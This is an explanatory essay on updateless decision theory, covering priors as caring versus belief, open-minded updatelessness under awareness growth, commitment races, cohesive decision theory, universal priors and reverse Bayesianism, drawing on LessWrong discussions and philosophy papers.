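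A commenter on Dai's post asked why, if weights are a matter of taste, people should not favour the worlds where everything goes their way. Another commenter replied by supposing that someone hears a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real. If that person would not respond by putting all their money into lottery tickets, they already care about more than the worlds in which they win.

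A more serious difficulty is that many people do not care about worlds they have ruled out. *What does probability really mean*, a later LessWrong post, reports that many people seem to prefer the caring interpretation, though the post's author has reservations. In the discussion of *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, one participant did not care about counterfactual worlds when the real one has problems to fix, and said the only reason not to update is that not updating might help in the future. Someone who comes to care only about the worlds that fit the evidence will act like an updating agent, so the caring interpretation excuses B only if the agent still cares about each world as much as it did before seeing the evidence.

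However, partial concern for ruled-out worlds is often enough. Suppose an agent counts these worlds at a fraction d of their prior weight. In counterfactual mugging, it pays if d is above 1%, because it weighs d × $10,000 against $100. If H offers a reward of 1 for B, the agent chooses B in W whenever d is above 0.7 × 2^-20, or about 7 × 10^-7. An agent that counts ruled-out worlds at a millionth of their prior weight would therefore refuse to pay Omega but still choose B.

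### Weights as fallible beliefs

On the opposing view, a prior can be wrong about what is real. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, David Matolcsi would not treat someone's 50% credence that Bigfoot is in the next room like a preference for chocolate over vanilla, though he finds it appealing to treat probabilities as subjective. Likewise, an agent with overwhelming evidence that it is in W has found that its prior was a poor guide.

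A world's low prior weight does not by itself show that neglecting it is a fault. Anyone who flips a coin forty times ends up with a record of weight about 2^-40 without having misjudged the coin. Showing that the prior was at fault requires a rival prior that did better and that somebody could have stated in advance. Suppose the agent is 99% confident in its original prior and gives 1% to a rival under which W has a weight of 2^-10. Both priors give H a weight of 2^-20. The combined weight of W is then about 0.01 × 2^-10, or 9.8 × 10^-6. Choosing B lowers expected reward in W by 0.7 times that, or 6.8 × 10^-6, while even a reward of 1 in H adds only 9.5 × 10^-7, so the agent now chooses A without updating.

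The agent can therefore include any doubt it can write down in its prior from the start. Doubts about which prior is right are harder to handle when nobody can yet spell them out. Demski argues in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that choosing a prior for an updateless agent requires a standard of correctness, and that accuracy is not enough. The most accurate prior would put all its weight on what actually happens. In the mugging, it would already give tails a probability of 1, so the agent would refuse to pay. Anyone who thinks the prior should treat the coin as fair is using a standard other than accuracy.

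Demski tentatively suggests that a coin is fair if it fits naturally into a sequence of flips that come up heads about half the time, with no pattern the agent could exploit. This works for coins, but nobody can draw a sequence of worlds and count how often W comes up.

Demski's essay supports the argument with a thought experiment in which designers have found the correct human utility function and need only choose a prior for an updateless AI. An imaginary critic proposes the human prior, because a broader one would make the AI sacrifice utility to worlds that people do not believe in, and a better-informed one might make it refuse trades that people would endorse. But the designers do not know exactly what the human prior is. They have two candidates, and giving both even odds would lead to a catastrophe by the standards of the correct one. They would want the AI to find out which is correct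 and drop the other. Demski thinks people are in the same position, because they are still working out which prior to endorse.

The commenter cousin_it objected that an ordinary updateless agent can handle this. Suppose one envelope contains $100, the other leads to a loss of $10,000, and a long computation reveals which is which. Opening one at random has an expected value of −$4,950. An updateless agent does the computation if it has time and otherwise leaves both envelopes alone.

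Demski replied that this fails when, under some hypotheses, what happens in other worlds also has value. Suppose an AI gives even odds to two hypotheses, that rainbows are valuable and that puppies are, and will observe which is true. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are valuable, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if puppies are. Before the observation, following the evidence has an expected value of (100 + 90)/2 = 95, while always making rainbows has an expected value of 50. Now suppose that, under each hypothesis, what the AI would make in the other world also counts at full value. Always making rainbows is then worth 200 on one hypothesis and 0 on the other, an average of 100. Following the evidence still averages 95, so the AI makes rainbows even after learning that puppies are valuable.

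In his reply to Demski's essay, Dai was less committed to the caring interpretation than he had been in 2009. He was not sure that priors are subjective, and thought philosophy had yet to work out what they are and what they should contain. He agreed that there were problems but doubted that they had much to do with learning. He was also not troubled by Demski's example in which Omega returns every week about the same coin, so that an updateless agent pays $100 each time, forever. If Dai is right, nobody can yet show that 2^-40 is the wrong weight for W.

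### Telling harmful updates from harmless ones

Martín Soto argued in a comment on Demski's essay that no general method can separate harmless updates from harmful ones, which leave the agent open to exploitation or lose it a reward from someone who predicts its behaviour. This would be a problem for an agent whose prior might be wrong, if it were meant to update on whatever exposes the prior's errors and stay updateless about everything else. A predictor could punish an agent for revising its prior just as it could punish one for reacting to a coin toss. In W, an agent that revises its prior and chooses A gains 0.7 if H is nonsense but forfeits a reward if H deserves its weight, and it can't tell which is true from what it sees in W.

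Soto's own post, *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, presents this as a trade-off. An agent that lets its actions depend on new information can respond better to its circumstances, but others can exploit that dependence. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If one driver will swerve on seeing that the other cannot, the other has a reason to lock the steering wheel. If both lock their wheels to avoid being exploited in this way, they crash.

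Yudkowsky saw no need for an updateless agent to avoid information, except when someone punishes learning as such. Soto agreed that updatelessness is exactly right for anyone who has a prior and only wants to maximise value under it. But he thought that updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments, because bad priors would trap them and agents with different priors would fail to coordinate. No policy does better on average than the updateless one under the agent's own prior, so Soto's objection has force only if there is some other standard for judging the agent's performance.

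Another commenter proposed updating on the results of computations but not on observations. Soto replied that there is no sharp line between the two, and that other agents might still exploit an agent that updates on computations. The proposal also would not help in W, because o is an observation.

Demski hoped for a compromise in which the agent pays Omega on some of its visits and does not sacrifice too much in any one branch. Soto objected that each single decision remains just as sharp a choice. Demski pointed out that an agent can also randomise. If H rewards the probability of choosing B, an agent that tosses a coin in W loses 0.35 on average and keeps half the reward. Soto preferred to study which updates are safe in our particular environment. He thought this would require almost ethical reflection on which worlds people care about and which they would give up, so the caring interpretation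 appears even in an argument against trusting the prior.

### Average value and guarantees in each world

The two interpretations suggest different tests of a policy. One test is V, the average value over the prior. The other is a guarantee that limits the policy's loss in every world, however small its weight, where the loss is how far the policy falls short of the best utility available in that world. With H at a weight of 2^-20 and a reward of 0.001, the results are:

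| Response to o | V compared with choosing A | Loss in W | Loss in H |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| B | +9.5 × 10^-10 | 0.7 | 0 |

B has the highest average value, but it cannot meet any loss limit below 0.7. A keeps the loss in both worlds to at most 0.001, and its V is within a billionth of the maximum. Someone who distrusts the prior can therefore get this protection by giving up almost no average value, even when that average is calculated with the prior.

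The loss is not always so small. If the reward in H is 1, A loses 1 there and B loses 0.7 in W, so neither response keeps both losses small. A conflict also arises when two worlds look alike to the agent. It sees o in both W and R, which has more prior weight than W, and no response to o suits both.

A workable guarantee must therefore allow some mistakes while the agent learns. One example is the bound on an updating predictor's total error, which is 27.7 for a 40-bit world. Learning theorists often ask for *no regret*, which means that the agent's average loss per step, relative to the best policy for its world, shrinks towards zero. A commenter on Demski's essay argued that no agent can both learn and be perfectly faithful to its prior, because learning eventually requires it to disregard counterfactual worlds. The commenter would have the agent follow its prior about physics but learn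 about logic. Long-run guarantees also offer little protection when a choice is irreversible. If the agent chooses between A and B only once, a loss of 0.7 has almost no effect on its average over many steps. Demski's Geometric UDT is meant to provide a guarantee for each hypothesis instead.

### Which failures count as faults

| Why the agent chooses B in W | Weights as caring | Weights as fallible beliefs |
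|---|---|---|
| Its search stopped too early | Fault | Fault |
| R looks the same and weighs more | No fault | No fault, unless the prior overrates R |
| H offers a reward, and its weight is well founded | No fault | No fault |
| H offers a reward, but its weight is an accident of the prior | Fault if the weights misstate what the agent cares about | Fault |

An inexact search wastes value on either interpretation, because choosing B benefits nobody in any world. On the caring interpretation the waste is at most 6.4 × 10^-13, but avoiding it can still be worth the effort. If the agent works out its response only on arrival, the effort also takes place in W, so the utility lost to it gets the same tiny weight. Giving up 0.01 of utility in W to gain 0.7 there is therefore worthwhile whatever weight W has.

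The two interpretations disagree about rewards in H. Someone who cares about H a million times as much as W has no reason to regret B, however clear it is that the agent is in W. For someone who treats the weights as beliefs, B is a mistake if H's weight is unjustified, as Lizard World's is. A prior can also be faulty under the caring interpretation, because few people care about worlds in proportion to 2^-K on one particular machine. If a designer picked the machine for convenience, its weights need not match what anyone cares about, and an agent whose prior used a different machine might have chosen A.

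## Revising the prior when new possibilities are conceived

One way to repair a faulty prior is to replace it and leave the rest of updateless choice unchanged. Macé and colleagues developed this method for agents whose priors omit a possibility. For example, a player might discover halfway through a board game that she had missed a crucial rule. This is *awareness growth*, in which she conceives of a possibility that her prior left out, rather than ordinary learning, in which she finds out which of the known possibilities is true.

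When a *closed-minded* updateless agent conceives of a new possibility, it ignores it and keeps its original policy. An *open-minded* agent works out which policy it should have chosen at the start, given everything it can now conceive of, and follows that policy from then on.

### The procedure

Call the moment from which the agent judges its policies time 0. Whenever an open-minded agent conceives of something new, it does the following:

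1. It notices that its awareness has grown.
2. It builds a new prior over everything it can now conceive of, giving each possibility the weight it now thinks that possibility should have had at time 0.
3. It follows the policy with the highest expected utility under the new prior, out of those that fit what it has already done.

The last condition means that open-mindedness can come too late. A driver who has already thrown away her steering wheel may conclude that she should have kept it, but she can no longer choose a policy that includes steering.

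Rebuilding a prior can add new worlds to it, which conditioning on evidence can never do. If an agent has divided all its probability between X and Y and then conceives of Z, conditioning leaves Z at zero, but rebuilding can give it a positive weight. Rebuilding also keeps the worlds that the agent has since ruled out. Suppose an agent in counterfactual mugging has seen tails and only then conceives of No-mega, who rewards people for refusing Omega. The agent's rebuilt prior still gives heads the same probability as tails in Omega's game, and the agent pays Omega if No-mega's new weight is below about 0.33.

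The procedure doesn't determine the new weights, and Pettigrew writes that epistemologists have no satisfactory account of how credences should change when awareness grows.

Closed-mindedness avoids this difficulty and is dynamically consistent, but it commits the agent to a plan made in ignorance. It can also leave her without instructions, for example if the missed rule of the board game forbids a move that the plan requires. Macé and colleagues suggest that she could become open-minded in such cases, or follow the permitted policy closest to her original one.

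### Chicken against a predictor

The main example is a version of chicken in which each driver can swerve or *dare* (drive straight on). One driver is a predictor, who moves first but already knows how the other driver, Alice, will respond to either move. Alice sees the predictor's move before making her own. She gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if both dare and crash. If both swerve, she loses less than 1.

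A *normal* predictor makes whichever move is best for itself, given Alice's policy. It dares if she would swerve in response, and swerves to avoid the crash if she would dare regardless. A *crazy* predictor dares whatever her policy is. It may still be rational, since it might have unusual preferences or have committed itself to daring on some principle of fairness. A predictor that dares by mistake also counts as crazy.

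Let p(C) be the prior probability that the predictor is crazy. Two policies matter:

| Alice's policy | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −10p(C) |
| Swerve only if the predictor dares | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Her other two policies never do better than the better of these. The two values are equal when p(C) = 1/10, so Alice should always dare if p(C) is lower and should swerve when dared if it is higher. Always daring is worth −0.5 at p(C) = 0.05 and −2 at p(C) = 0.2.

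An updating agent would swerve after any dare, because by then −1 is better than −10 whichever type of predictor it faces. A normal predictor foresees this and dares, so the updating agent gets −1 in every game. With p(C) = 0.05, an updateless Alice does better on average, but she crashes in one game out of twenty. When the predictor dares, she knows that it is crazy and that they will crash, because a normal predictor would have foreseen her policy of daring and swerved. She still drives on, for the same reason that an updateless agent pays Omega after seeing tails.

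### Conceiving of the crazy predictor

Now suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors, so her prior doesn't include them. She expects any predictor to swerve if she always dares, so she adopts that policy and expects to get 0.

Then the predictor dares. The agent's prior and policy together gave this event zero probability, so she cannot condition on it. Macé and colleagues assume that the surprise makes her conceive of the crazy type, though they note that she might instead doubt her senses.

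If she now revises her prior to treat the two types as equally likely, always daring is worth −5, so she swerves. Macé and colleagues call this way of setting the prior unrealistic. She might do better to consider how often evolution would produce an opponent that always dares. Suppose she concludes that p(C) should have been 0.02. Always daring is then worth −0.2, so she dares and crashes, even though she has now conceived of the crazy type and can tell she is facing it.

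The table compares this open-minded Alice with a closed-minded one and with one who updates. It judges all three by the rebuilt prior.

| Agent | If p(C) should have been 0.02 | If p(C) should have been 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | Dares, worth −0.2 | Dares, worth −5 |
| Open-minded | Dares, worth −0.2 | Swerves, worth −1 |
| Updating | Swerves, worth −1 | Swerves, worth −1 |

Open-mindedness changes what Alice does only if the new possibility should have had enough weight at time 0 to change her plan.

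### How a normal predictor can exploit open-mindedness

Alice's policy must cover what she would do after her awareness grows, and the predictor foresees this. Suppose her rebuilt prior would put p(C) above 1/10. A normal predictor then knows that if it dares, Alice will conceive of the crazy type and swerve, so it dares and she gets −1. If her policy had been to dare whatever new possibilities she conceived of, the predictor would have swerved and she would have got 0.

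Macé and colleagues call an agent *exploitable* through awareness growth if some adversary does best by making the agent conceive of something new, and the agent's revised policy then does worse against that adversary than its old policy would have. Both policies are evaluated under the agent's new prior.

Being exploitable need not be a mistake. Compared with always daring, swerving after a dare saves Alice 9 against a crazy predictor and costs her 1 against a normal one. Her average gain is

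9p(C) − (1 − p(C)) = 10p(C) − 1

With p(C) = 0.5, protection from the crash adds 4.5 and exploitation takes away 0.5, so she gains 4 overall. The normal predictor takes advantage of her, but a policy that prevented this would leave her worse off.

### Choosing between optimality and protection

Macé and colleagues define two versions of open-mindedness. The *ex ante optimal* version is the procedure already described, which always follows the best available policy under the rebuilt prior. The *unexploitable* version does the same unless changing policy would make the agent exploitable, in which case the agent keeps to a policy that was acceptable before its awareness grew. Under the unexploitable version, a player who discovers a rule she had missed can still change her plan, as long as no opponent could profit from pointing it out.

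No rule can always give the agent a policy that is both optimal and unexploitable. With p(C) = 0.5, swerving after a dare is optimal but exploitable. Always daring is the only unexploitable policy that fits Alice's original plan, but it is worth −5 instead of −1. The same conflict arises whenever an adversary can reveal a possibility that changes the agent's mind, and the change hurts the agent in worlds with that adversary but is still the best choice across all worlds.

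Macé and colleagues prefer the ex ante optimal version and think the unexploitable one gives too much importance to avoiding exploitation. If Alice endorses her new prior and wants to maximize expected utility under it, she has to accept that normal predictors will sometimes take advantage of her. This seems right, because the expected utility already includes what she loses to them. The unexploitable version in effect counts that loss twice. It also has a practical drawback, since an Alice who follows it will crash into a crazy predictor even after conceiving of that type.

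The conflict is less severe if Alice can randomise, which the example leaves out. Suppose the predictor has the same payoffs as Alice and can foresee only the probability with which she will dare. If she dares slightly more than one time in ten after a dare, a normal predictor expects to lose slightly more than 1 by daring, so it swerves and she gets 0. Against a crazy predictor, she averages about

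0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−10) = −1.9

This policy is unexploitable and worth about −1.9p(C), so it beats always swerving when p(C) is below about 0.53. Above that level, the optimal policy again lets normal predictors exploit her.

According to Macé and colleagues, an open-minded agent would want to become closed-minded only for certain reasons. Rebuilding its priors might take too much computation, or the agent might expect the new priors to lead to beliefs or preferences that it does not now endorse. Other agents might also treat a closed-minded agent differently. For example, they may find its policy easier to simulate, which would make its commitments more effective.

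### Commitment races

The proposal grew out of a worry about agents that commit too early. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences, and so ignore how their present incentives arose. Such an agent threatens others if it expects them to give in, and gives in to credible threats itself. Each agent therefore wants to commit before the others do, like a driver in a game of chicken who locks the steering wheel, even though all of them would benefit from thinking for longer.

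Whether a commitment comes "before" an agent's own choice depends on whether the agent has learned about it, or worked it out, by the time it chooses, and not necessarily on clock time. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so the race to commit also puts pressure on agents to become updateless early. Kokotajlo recalls deciding to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and being glad a few years later that he had had no way to make the decision binding.

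His example of a disaster involves two AI systems that each commit to punishing bullies severely but have slightly different ideas of what bullying is. One defines it as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. When they meet years later, each sees the other as a bully, and they go to war.

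Closed-minded agents would fight this war even after understanding how it came about. An open-minded agent that learned of the other standard could ask whether it would have made the same commitment had it known that reasonable opponents might use a different one. It would then drop the commitment if the rebuilt prior favoured doing so and its earlier actions still allowed it to. Macé and colleagues have cases like this in mind, and use the crazy driver as a simpler stand-in for an opponent with an unfamiliar idea of fairness.

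### Racing to shape each other's awareness

Kokotajlo doubted that open-mindedness ends the race to commit. In the discussion under the post by Macé and colleagues, he argued that agents can influence each other's rebuilt priors. If one agent does something crazy that the others had not thought of, they will add that possibility to their priors, perhaps with a lot of weight. The best policy under the new prior may then be to do what the crazy agent wants. A bully could therefore threaten an open-minded agent and expect it to give in once its awareness had grown, even though the agent never conditions on the threat. Agents would still race to commit, now to shape what others conceive of.

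The reply to this objection is that the agent is no worse off than it would have been with full awareness. If Alice had known about crazy predictors from the start and given them the same weight, she would have chosen to swerve, and normal predictors would have taken advantage of that too. Open-mindedness gives others an incentive to reveal only things she would have wanted to know at time 0. It also lets an agent keep thinking after becoming updateless, because the agent can still change a policy it chose from a poor prior.

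This reply answers the charge that open-mindedness creates a new weakness, but it doesn't show that the race stops. Kokotajlo asked why this kind of exploitation should be less objectionable than the ordinary kind, in which someone discovers that an agent gives in to threats and so threatens it. The comparison with full awareness doesn't remove that ordinary problem, which a fully aware agent may also have.

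How much a bully can gain depends on how the victim sets the new weight. If Alice's reasoning about her opponents gives crazy predictors a weight of 0.02, a normal predictor that dares will only cause a crash. If she raises the weight to 0.5 because she has just seen a predictor dare, she is letting evidence into a prior that should exclude it, and any normal predictor can produce that evidence. Kokotajlo allowed that a rebuilt prior may be harder to influence than beliefs that respond to all evidence. Once Alice has conceived of the crazy type, another dare reveals no new possibility, so it gives her no reason to rebuild her prior again.

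Another difficulty is that normal predictors might turn themselves into crazy ones. Suppose half of all predictors have committed themselves to daring, but nine in ten of those did so only because they foresaw that Alice would swerve. If her policy had been to always dare, only 5% of predictors would have committed themselves, and the policy would have been worth −0.5 instead of −5. Swerving is worth −1, so she should dare. Macé and colleagues' definition of expected utility allows for this, because it evaluates a policy using the probability each outcome would have if Alice followed that policy. But to apply it, she has to know why her opponents committed themselves as well as how many did.

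Kokotajlo also questioned whether an agent can separate what it has observed from what it has worked out by reasoning. A rebuilt prior is supposed to leave out observations, but an agent that keeps reasoning will keep changing its prior, so agents could race over their reasoning instead. Suppose Omega bases a mugging on a mathematical statement that the agent first conceives of when it sees a proof. To be open-minded, the agent would need the credence it should have had in the statement without the proof, and nobody knows how to determine that. The authors agreed that this is a problem, but said it affects every decision theory that needs prior probabilities for mathematical statements. They had left uncertainty about such statements out of their model.

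### Whether a revocable commitment loses value

Dagon, another commenter on the post, objected that a commitment loses value if its maker can revoke it. Suppose Alice is more than 99.9% sure that she is committing before a rational opponent does. She should commit to daring. If she can revoke that commitment, her opponent may commit in the meantime, and she will then have to swerve. She would have done better with a commitment her opponent knew was firm. In Dagon's view, only the chance of an irrational opponent could justify a weaker commitment, and Alice should include that chance in her probabilities from the start. She cannot justify a choice now by saying that she will soon know better, since nobody can expect their own evidence to push their beliefs in a particular direction.

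Macé and colleagues answered that Alice gives up no expected utility in the sense that matters, because she follows the policy that was best under the prior she should have had. She also does not break the rule against expecting one's beliefs to move in a particular direction, because she had not conceived of crazy predictors and so never expected them to become more likely.

Dagon's own figure shows that an open-minded commitment is firmer than the objection suggests. If Alice conceives of crazy predictors and decides that they should have had a weight of 0.001, always daring is worth −0.01, so she keeps her commitment. She changes course only if their weight should have been above 1/10. She may get the weight wrong. If she puts it at 0.5 when only 5% of predictors are crazy, she swerves for −1 when daring would have averaged −0.5. But with these payoffs, wrongly swerving lowers her average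 payoff by at most 1, while wrongly daring can lower it by up to 9.

The authors agreed with part of the objection. Alice can and should reserve some probability for a *catch-all*, the hypothesis that all the specific possibilities she has thought of are wrong. This might stop her from making some bad commitments. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson defends the related position that standard Bayesian theory handles awareness growth well and that the usual complaint about its reliance on catch-alls fails.

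A catch-all still leaves open what to do when a specific hypothesis comes to mind. Suppose Alice gives her catch-all a weight of 0.05 and assumes that any unknown type of predictor would dare. Always daring is then worth −0.5, so she adopts that policy. Later she conceives of the crazy type in detail and concludes that it should have had a weight of 0.3. By her new prior, her policy is worth −3. Macé and colleagues recommend that she judge the policy by the weight she now thinks is right rather than the weight she gave the catch-all.

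### Meacham's reconstructed initial credences

The idea of acting on a reconstructed prior is older than the work on awareness growth. Meacham used it in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) to reply to a defence of standard decision theory. The defence responded to a case in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, starting with a half and then a quarter, and offers them to Eve one at a time. Each piece adds its size to her utility, but she loses 10 if she accepts infinitely many. Any single piece is worth taking, whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. The defenders said the theory was not to blame, because Eve would have avoided this loss if she could have bound herself to stop.

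Meacham answered that other theories let her stop without any power to bind herself. One is *cohesive decision theory*, which tells an agent to do what it would have bound itself to do at the start. It gives each complete strategy S the value

Σ ic(w:S) iu(w)

where the sum runs over worlds, ic(w:S) is the agent's initial credence in world w on the supposition that it follows S, and iu(w) is its initial utility for that world. This is essentially the ex ante value V. What the agent learns still affects its acts, because a strategy can assign different acts to different current credences.

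A real agent may not know what its initial credences were, so Meacham also gave a version that averages over the possibilities:

Σ cr(ic) Σ ic(w:S) u(w)

Here cr(ic) is the agent's current credence that its initial credences were ic, and u is its current utility function. Suppose Alice is unsure whether her initial credence in crazy predictors was 0.02 or 0.3. If she thinks 0.02 is three times as likely, the average is 0.75 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.09, so daring is worth −0.9 and she dares. If she thinks the two are equally likely, the average is 0.16 and she swerves.

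Meacham offered several readings of "initial credences". Taking them as the first credences the agent ever had seemed arbitrary to him. He preferred to treat them as *ur-priors*, the credences the agent ought to have if it had no evidence. On another reading, they are the initial credences of an ideal person in the agent's situation.

Cohesive decision theory does not address awareness growth, but ur-priors can accommodate it. In the discussion of the post by Macé and colleagues, one of them suggested reading an ur-prior as the prior one would or should have had with greater awareness. When an agent conceives of something new, its ur-prior changes, and its ranking of plans may change too. Meacham's averaging would then let the agent act while still unsure how to rebuild its prior.

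Averaging also suits the designers in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, who have two candidates for the human prior and want their AI to find out which is correct. If cr is the AI's current credence in each candidate, it can shift towards one of them as the AI learns more about people's priors. The weights each candidate gives to worlds stay fixed, so the AI can change its mind about which prior is correct while remaining updateless about Omega's coin.

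People have objected to cohesive decision theories on the grounds that an agent should do what seems reasonable on its current credences. Meacham replied that this begs the question if "reasonable" just means maximising expected utility on those credences, because that is the rule in dispute. He thought decision theories should be judged by whether their advice is intuitively right, and admitted that cohesive theories sometimes give odd advice. For example, because they evaluate a strategy as if the agent were sure to follow it, they tell an alcoholic to go to a bar for the atmosphere and not drink, even though she expects to start drinking once there. An open-minded agent can make a similar error. Alice evaluates always daring as if she will keep to it, although she will abandon it if a dare makes her think of something new.

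Open-minded updatelessness is meant to include revisions that come from reflecting on how to set priors, as well as those prompted by new possibilities, as one of its proposers explained in a comment on Demski's essay. An agent could then rebuild its prior without conceiving of any new world, which matters if the prior already includes every computable one.

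## Whether that revision helps when the prior already covers every computable world

An agent with an exact universal prior gives every computable world positive weight from the start, so it can never conceive of a new one. Nothing therefore prompts an open-minded agent of this kind to rebuild its prior. *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that* (Romanovskiy, 2022) quotes Glymour's remark that "an ideal Bayesian would never suffer the embarrassment of a novel theory". Glymour meant this as a criticism, since scientists come up with new theories all the time.

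Suppose Alice's prior gives a weight of 2^-40 to crazy predictors, who dare whatever her policy is, and nearly all the rest to normal predictors. She then loses an average of 10 × 2^-40, or about 9.1 × 10^-12, by always daring, and 1 by swerving after a dare. So she dares, and if the predictor is crazy, she crashes. The crash shows her no new possibility, because her prior already included crazy predictors. Even if she rebuilt her prior, she would swerve only if their new weight were above 1/10, about 1.1 × 10^11 times the old one, which would require shortening their description from 40 bits to 3.

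This is a hard case because the normal type has so much more weight. If both types take many bits to describe, Alice should swerve once the crazy type has more than a ninth of the normal type's weight, as it would if the crazy type took 40 bits and the normal type 37. The gap might well be that small, since the description of a driver who always dares does not need to include a program for predicting Alice. The correction needed is also smaller in some other cases. If H has a weight of 2^-20 and yields 0.001 for choosing B, the agent switches to A once W's weight rises about 1,500-fold.

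### Worlds that a practical search has not reached

No real agent has an exact universal prior, because no program can compute one. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, describes a common substitute, which is to search for a fixed time and use the shortest program found. This search misses programs that are too long or too slow. If W's program is one of them, the agent's actual prior omits W, and the agent can conceive of W later.

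Even a better approximation will miss some computable worlds, as Neth explains using an argument that Putnam published in 1963. Given any prior over infinite sequences of bits whose probabilities a program can compute, another program can produce a sequence to which that prior gives zero probability. The second program first writes a 0. At each later step, it computes the probability that the prior gives to a 1, given the bits so far, and writes a 1 if that probability is below one half and a 0 otherwise. After the first bit, the prior therefore never gives the next bit a probability above one half. Each new bit at least halves the probability of the sequence so far, so the whole infinite sequence has probability zero. For a prior that treats every bit as a fair coin flip, the missing sequence is an endless string of zeros. Another computable prior can give that string positive probability,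 but it will miss some other sequence.

Neth poses a dilemma for defenders of universal priors. They say that the choice of machine matters little because the priors converge as data come in, and that uncomputability matters little because approximations exist. But two approximations may rule out different sequences, and then nothing guarantees that they converge. Neth cites a theorem by Nielsen and Stewart showing that they may even move towards maximal disagreement as they receive the same evidence. The worlds that open-minded agents can discover therefore depend on how they search. If two agents approximate the same universal prior, one might have W in its prior from the start while the other reconsiders its policy on reaching W.

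One could reply that the agent's real prior is the exact one and the approximation is only a tool for calculating it, so finding W's program would correct a calculation and would not count as awareness growth. But Neth doubts that a physical agent can adopt a prior it cannot compute. Steele and Stefánsson's definition of awareness in *Beyond Uncertainty* also supports treating the agent as unaware. They count someone as aware of a possibility only if she could take it into account in her decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. An agent that would need a longer search to find W does not meet this condition.

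Whichever view is right, the discovery may change nothing. The agent still has to give W a weight, and Macé and colleagues mention simplicity as one possible principle for choosing it. Under that principle, W gets 2^-40, the same weight it would have had if the agent had known about it from the start. If Alice discovers crazy predictors and sets their weight this way, she keeps daring.

The agent may also never notice that a world is missing from its prior. Alice's prior gave the dare probability zero because she had not thought of crazy predictors, so seeing it made her think again. But a prior can give an infinite sequence probability zero while giving every finite part of it a positive probability, as the fair-coin prior does with the infinite string of zeros. An agent in such a world never sees anything to which its prior gives probability zero.

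### What weight a new hypothesis should get

Karni and Vierø proposed the best-known rule for awareness growth, *reverse Bayesianism*, in 2013. If A and B are incompatible possibilities that the agent already knew about, and both had positive probability, the ratio between them should stay the same:

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

P and P⁺ are the agent's probabilities before and after its awareness grows. A universal prior follows this rule when a search finds a missing program. The weights are 2^-K / Z, and adding W changes only the normalizing constant Z, so all the old weights shrink in the same proportion.

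The rule does not determine how much the old weights shrink. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) note in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* that it does not fully determine the new probabilities, and they add an assumption that narrows them down. The rule alone allows Alice to halve her old weights and give the crazy type one half, in which case she swerves. It also allows her to give the crazy type 2^-40, in which case she dares.

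The rule can even force the new weight to be zero when categories overlap. Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, imagines a guest in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. The guest hears singing in the shower and gives Bob and the landlord a probability of 0.5 each, so "tenant" also gets 0.5. Then it occurs to the guest that there might be another tenant. "Landlord" and "tenant" must stay equal, so each keeps 0.5. "Landlord" and "Bob" must also stay equal, so Bob keeps 0.5, and nothing is left for the other tenant.

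Alice could run into the same problem. Suppose she had given even odds to facing a predictor or an ordinary driver, and had assumed that every predictor was normal. If she kept both the ratio of ordinary drivers to predictors and the ratio of ordinary drivers to normal predictors, crazy predictors would get zero probability.

Steele and Stefánsson object that a new possibility can be a good reason to change the old ratios. In one of their examples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He concludes that the two are having an affair. Someone then suggests that they may be planning a surprise birthday party for him, which makes an affair less likely relative to their being warm friends. One reply is that awareness grows first, leaving the ratios unchanged, and a separate piece of learning then changes them. Steele and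 Stefánsson reject this reply because the second step would have no clear cause.

The example is less of a problem for an updateless agent, because its rebuilt prior has to leave out the visit anyway. Thinking of the party changes how strongly the visit suggests an affair, but it need not change how likely an affair was, compared with friendship, before the man saw anything.

In other work, Steele and Stefánsson restrict the rule to cases where the new possibility is not evidence for one old possibility over the other. Mahtani gives a counterexample in which someone believes that a fair coin must have a lion on its tails side, then learns that some coins of this kind have Stonehenge there instead. "Heads" and "lion" are both incompatible with "Stonehenge", so even the restricted rule keeps their probabilities equal. If Stonehenge gets probability 0.1, the probability of heads falls from 0.5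 to 0.45, although nobody has any reason to doubt that the coin is fair.

This problem goes away if the agent gives weights to complete worlds, as the formula for V requires. Learning about the other design adds two worlds with a Stonehenge coin, one for heads and one for tails. If each gets 0.1 and the two lion-coin worlds fall from 0.5 to 0.4 each, the old worlds keep their ratio and the probability of heads stays at 0.5. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, likewise proposes that an agent revise its set of possibilities before extending its beliefs to them. Reverse Bayesianism may well be defensible in this form, but the agent must still choose the total weight of the new worlds.

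A catch-all hypothesis limits that total. Romanovskiy explains that a new hypothesis takes its weight from the probability the agent had reserved for the catch-all, so Alice could raise the crazy type above 1/10 only if her reserve was above 1/10. Romanovskiy also reports Earman's complaint that each new hypothesis uses up part of the reserve, so later ones may start too low to catch up. If the reserve is 0.3 and each new hypothesis takes half of what remains, the first gets 0.15 and the second gets 0.075. Alice would then swerve only if the crazy type were the first.

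Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can make sense of "all other ways the world might be", though they accept a more modest catch-all for whatever the agent suspects it has overlooked. De Canson sees awareness growth as drawing finer distinctions among possibilities the agent already had. That view suits an approximate universal prior, where the catch-all can stand for all the programs that the search has not reached. Suppose these have a total weight of 2^-10, spread over 2^30 worlds of 40 bits each. Even the whole catch-all is far too small to make Alice swerve, and W's weight within it is only 2^-40. Giving W the entire catch-all would raise its weight a billionfold just because the agent found it first.

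### Treating tiny weights as unawareness

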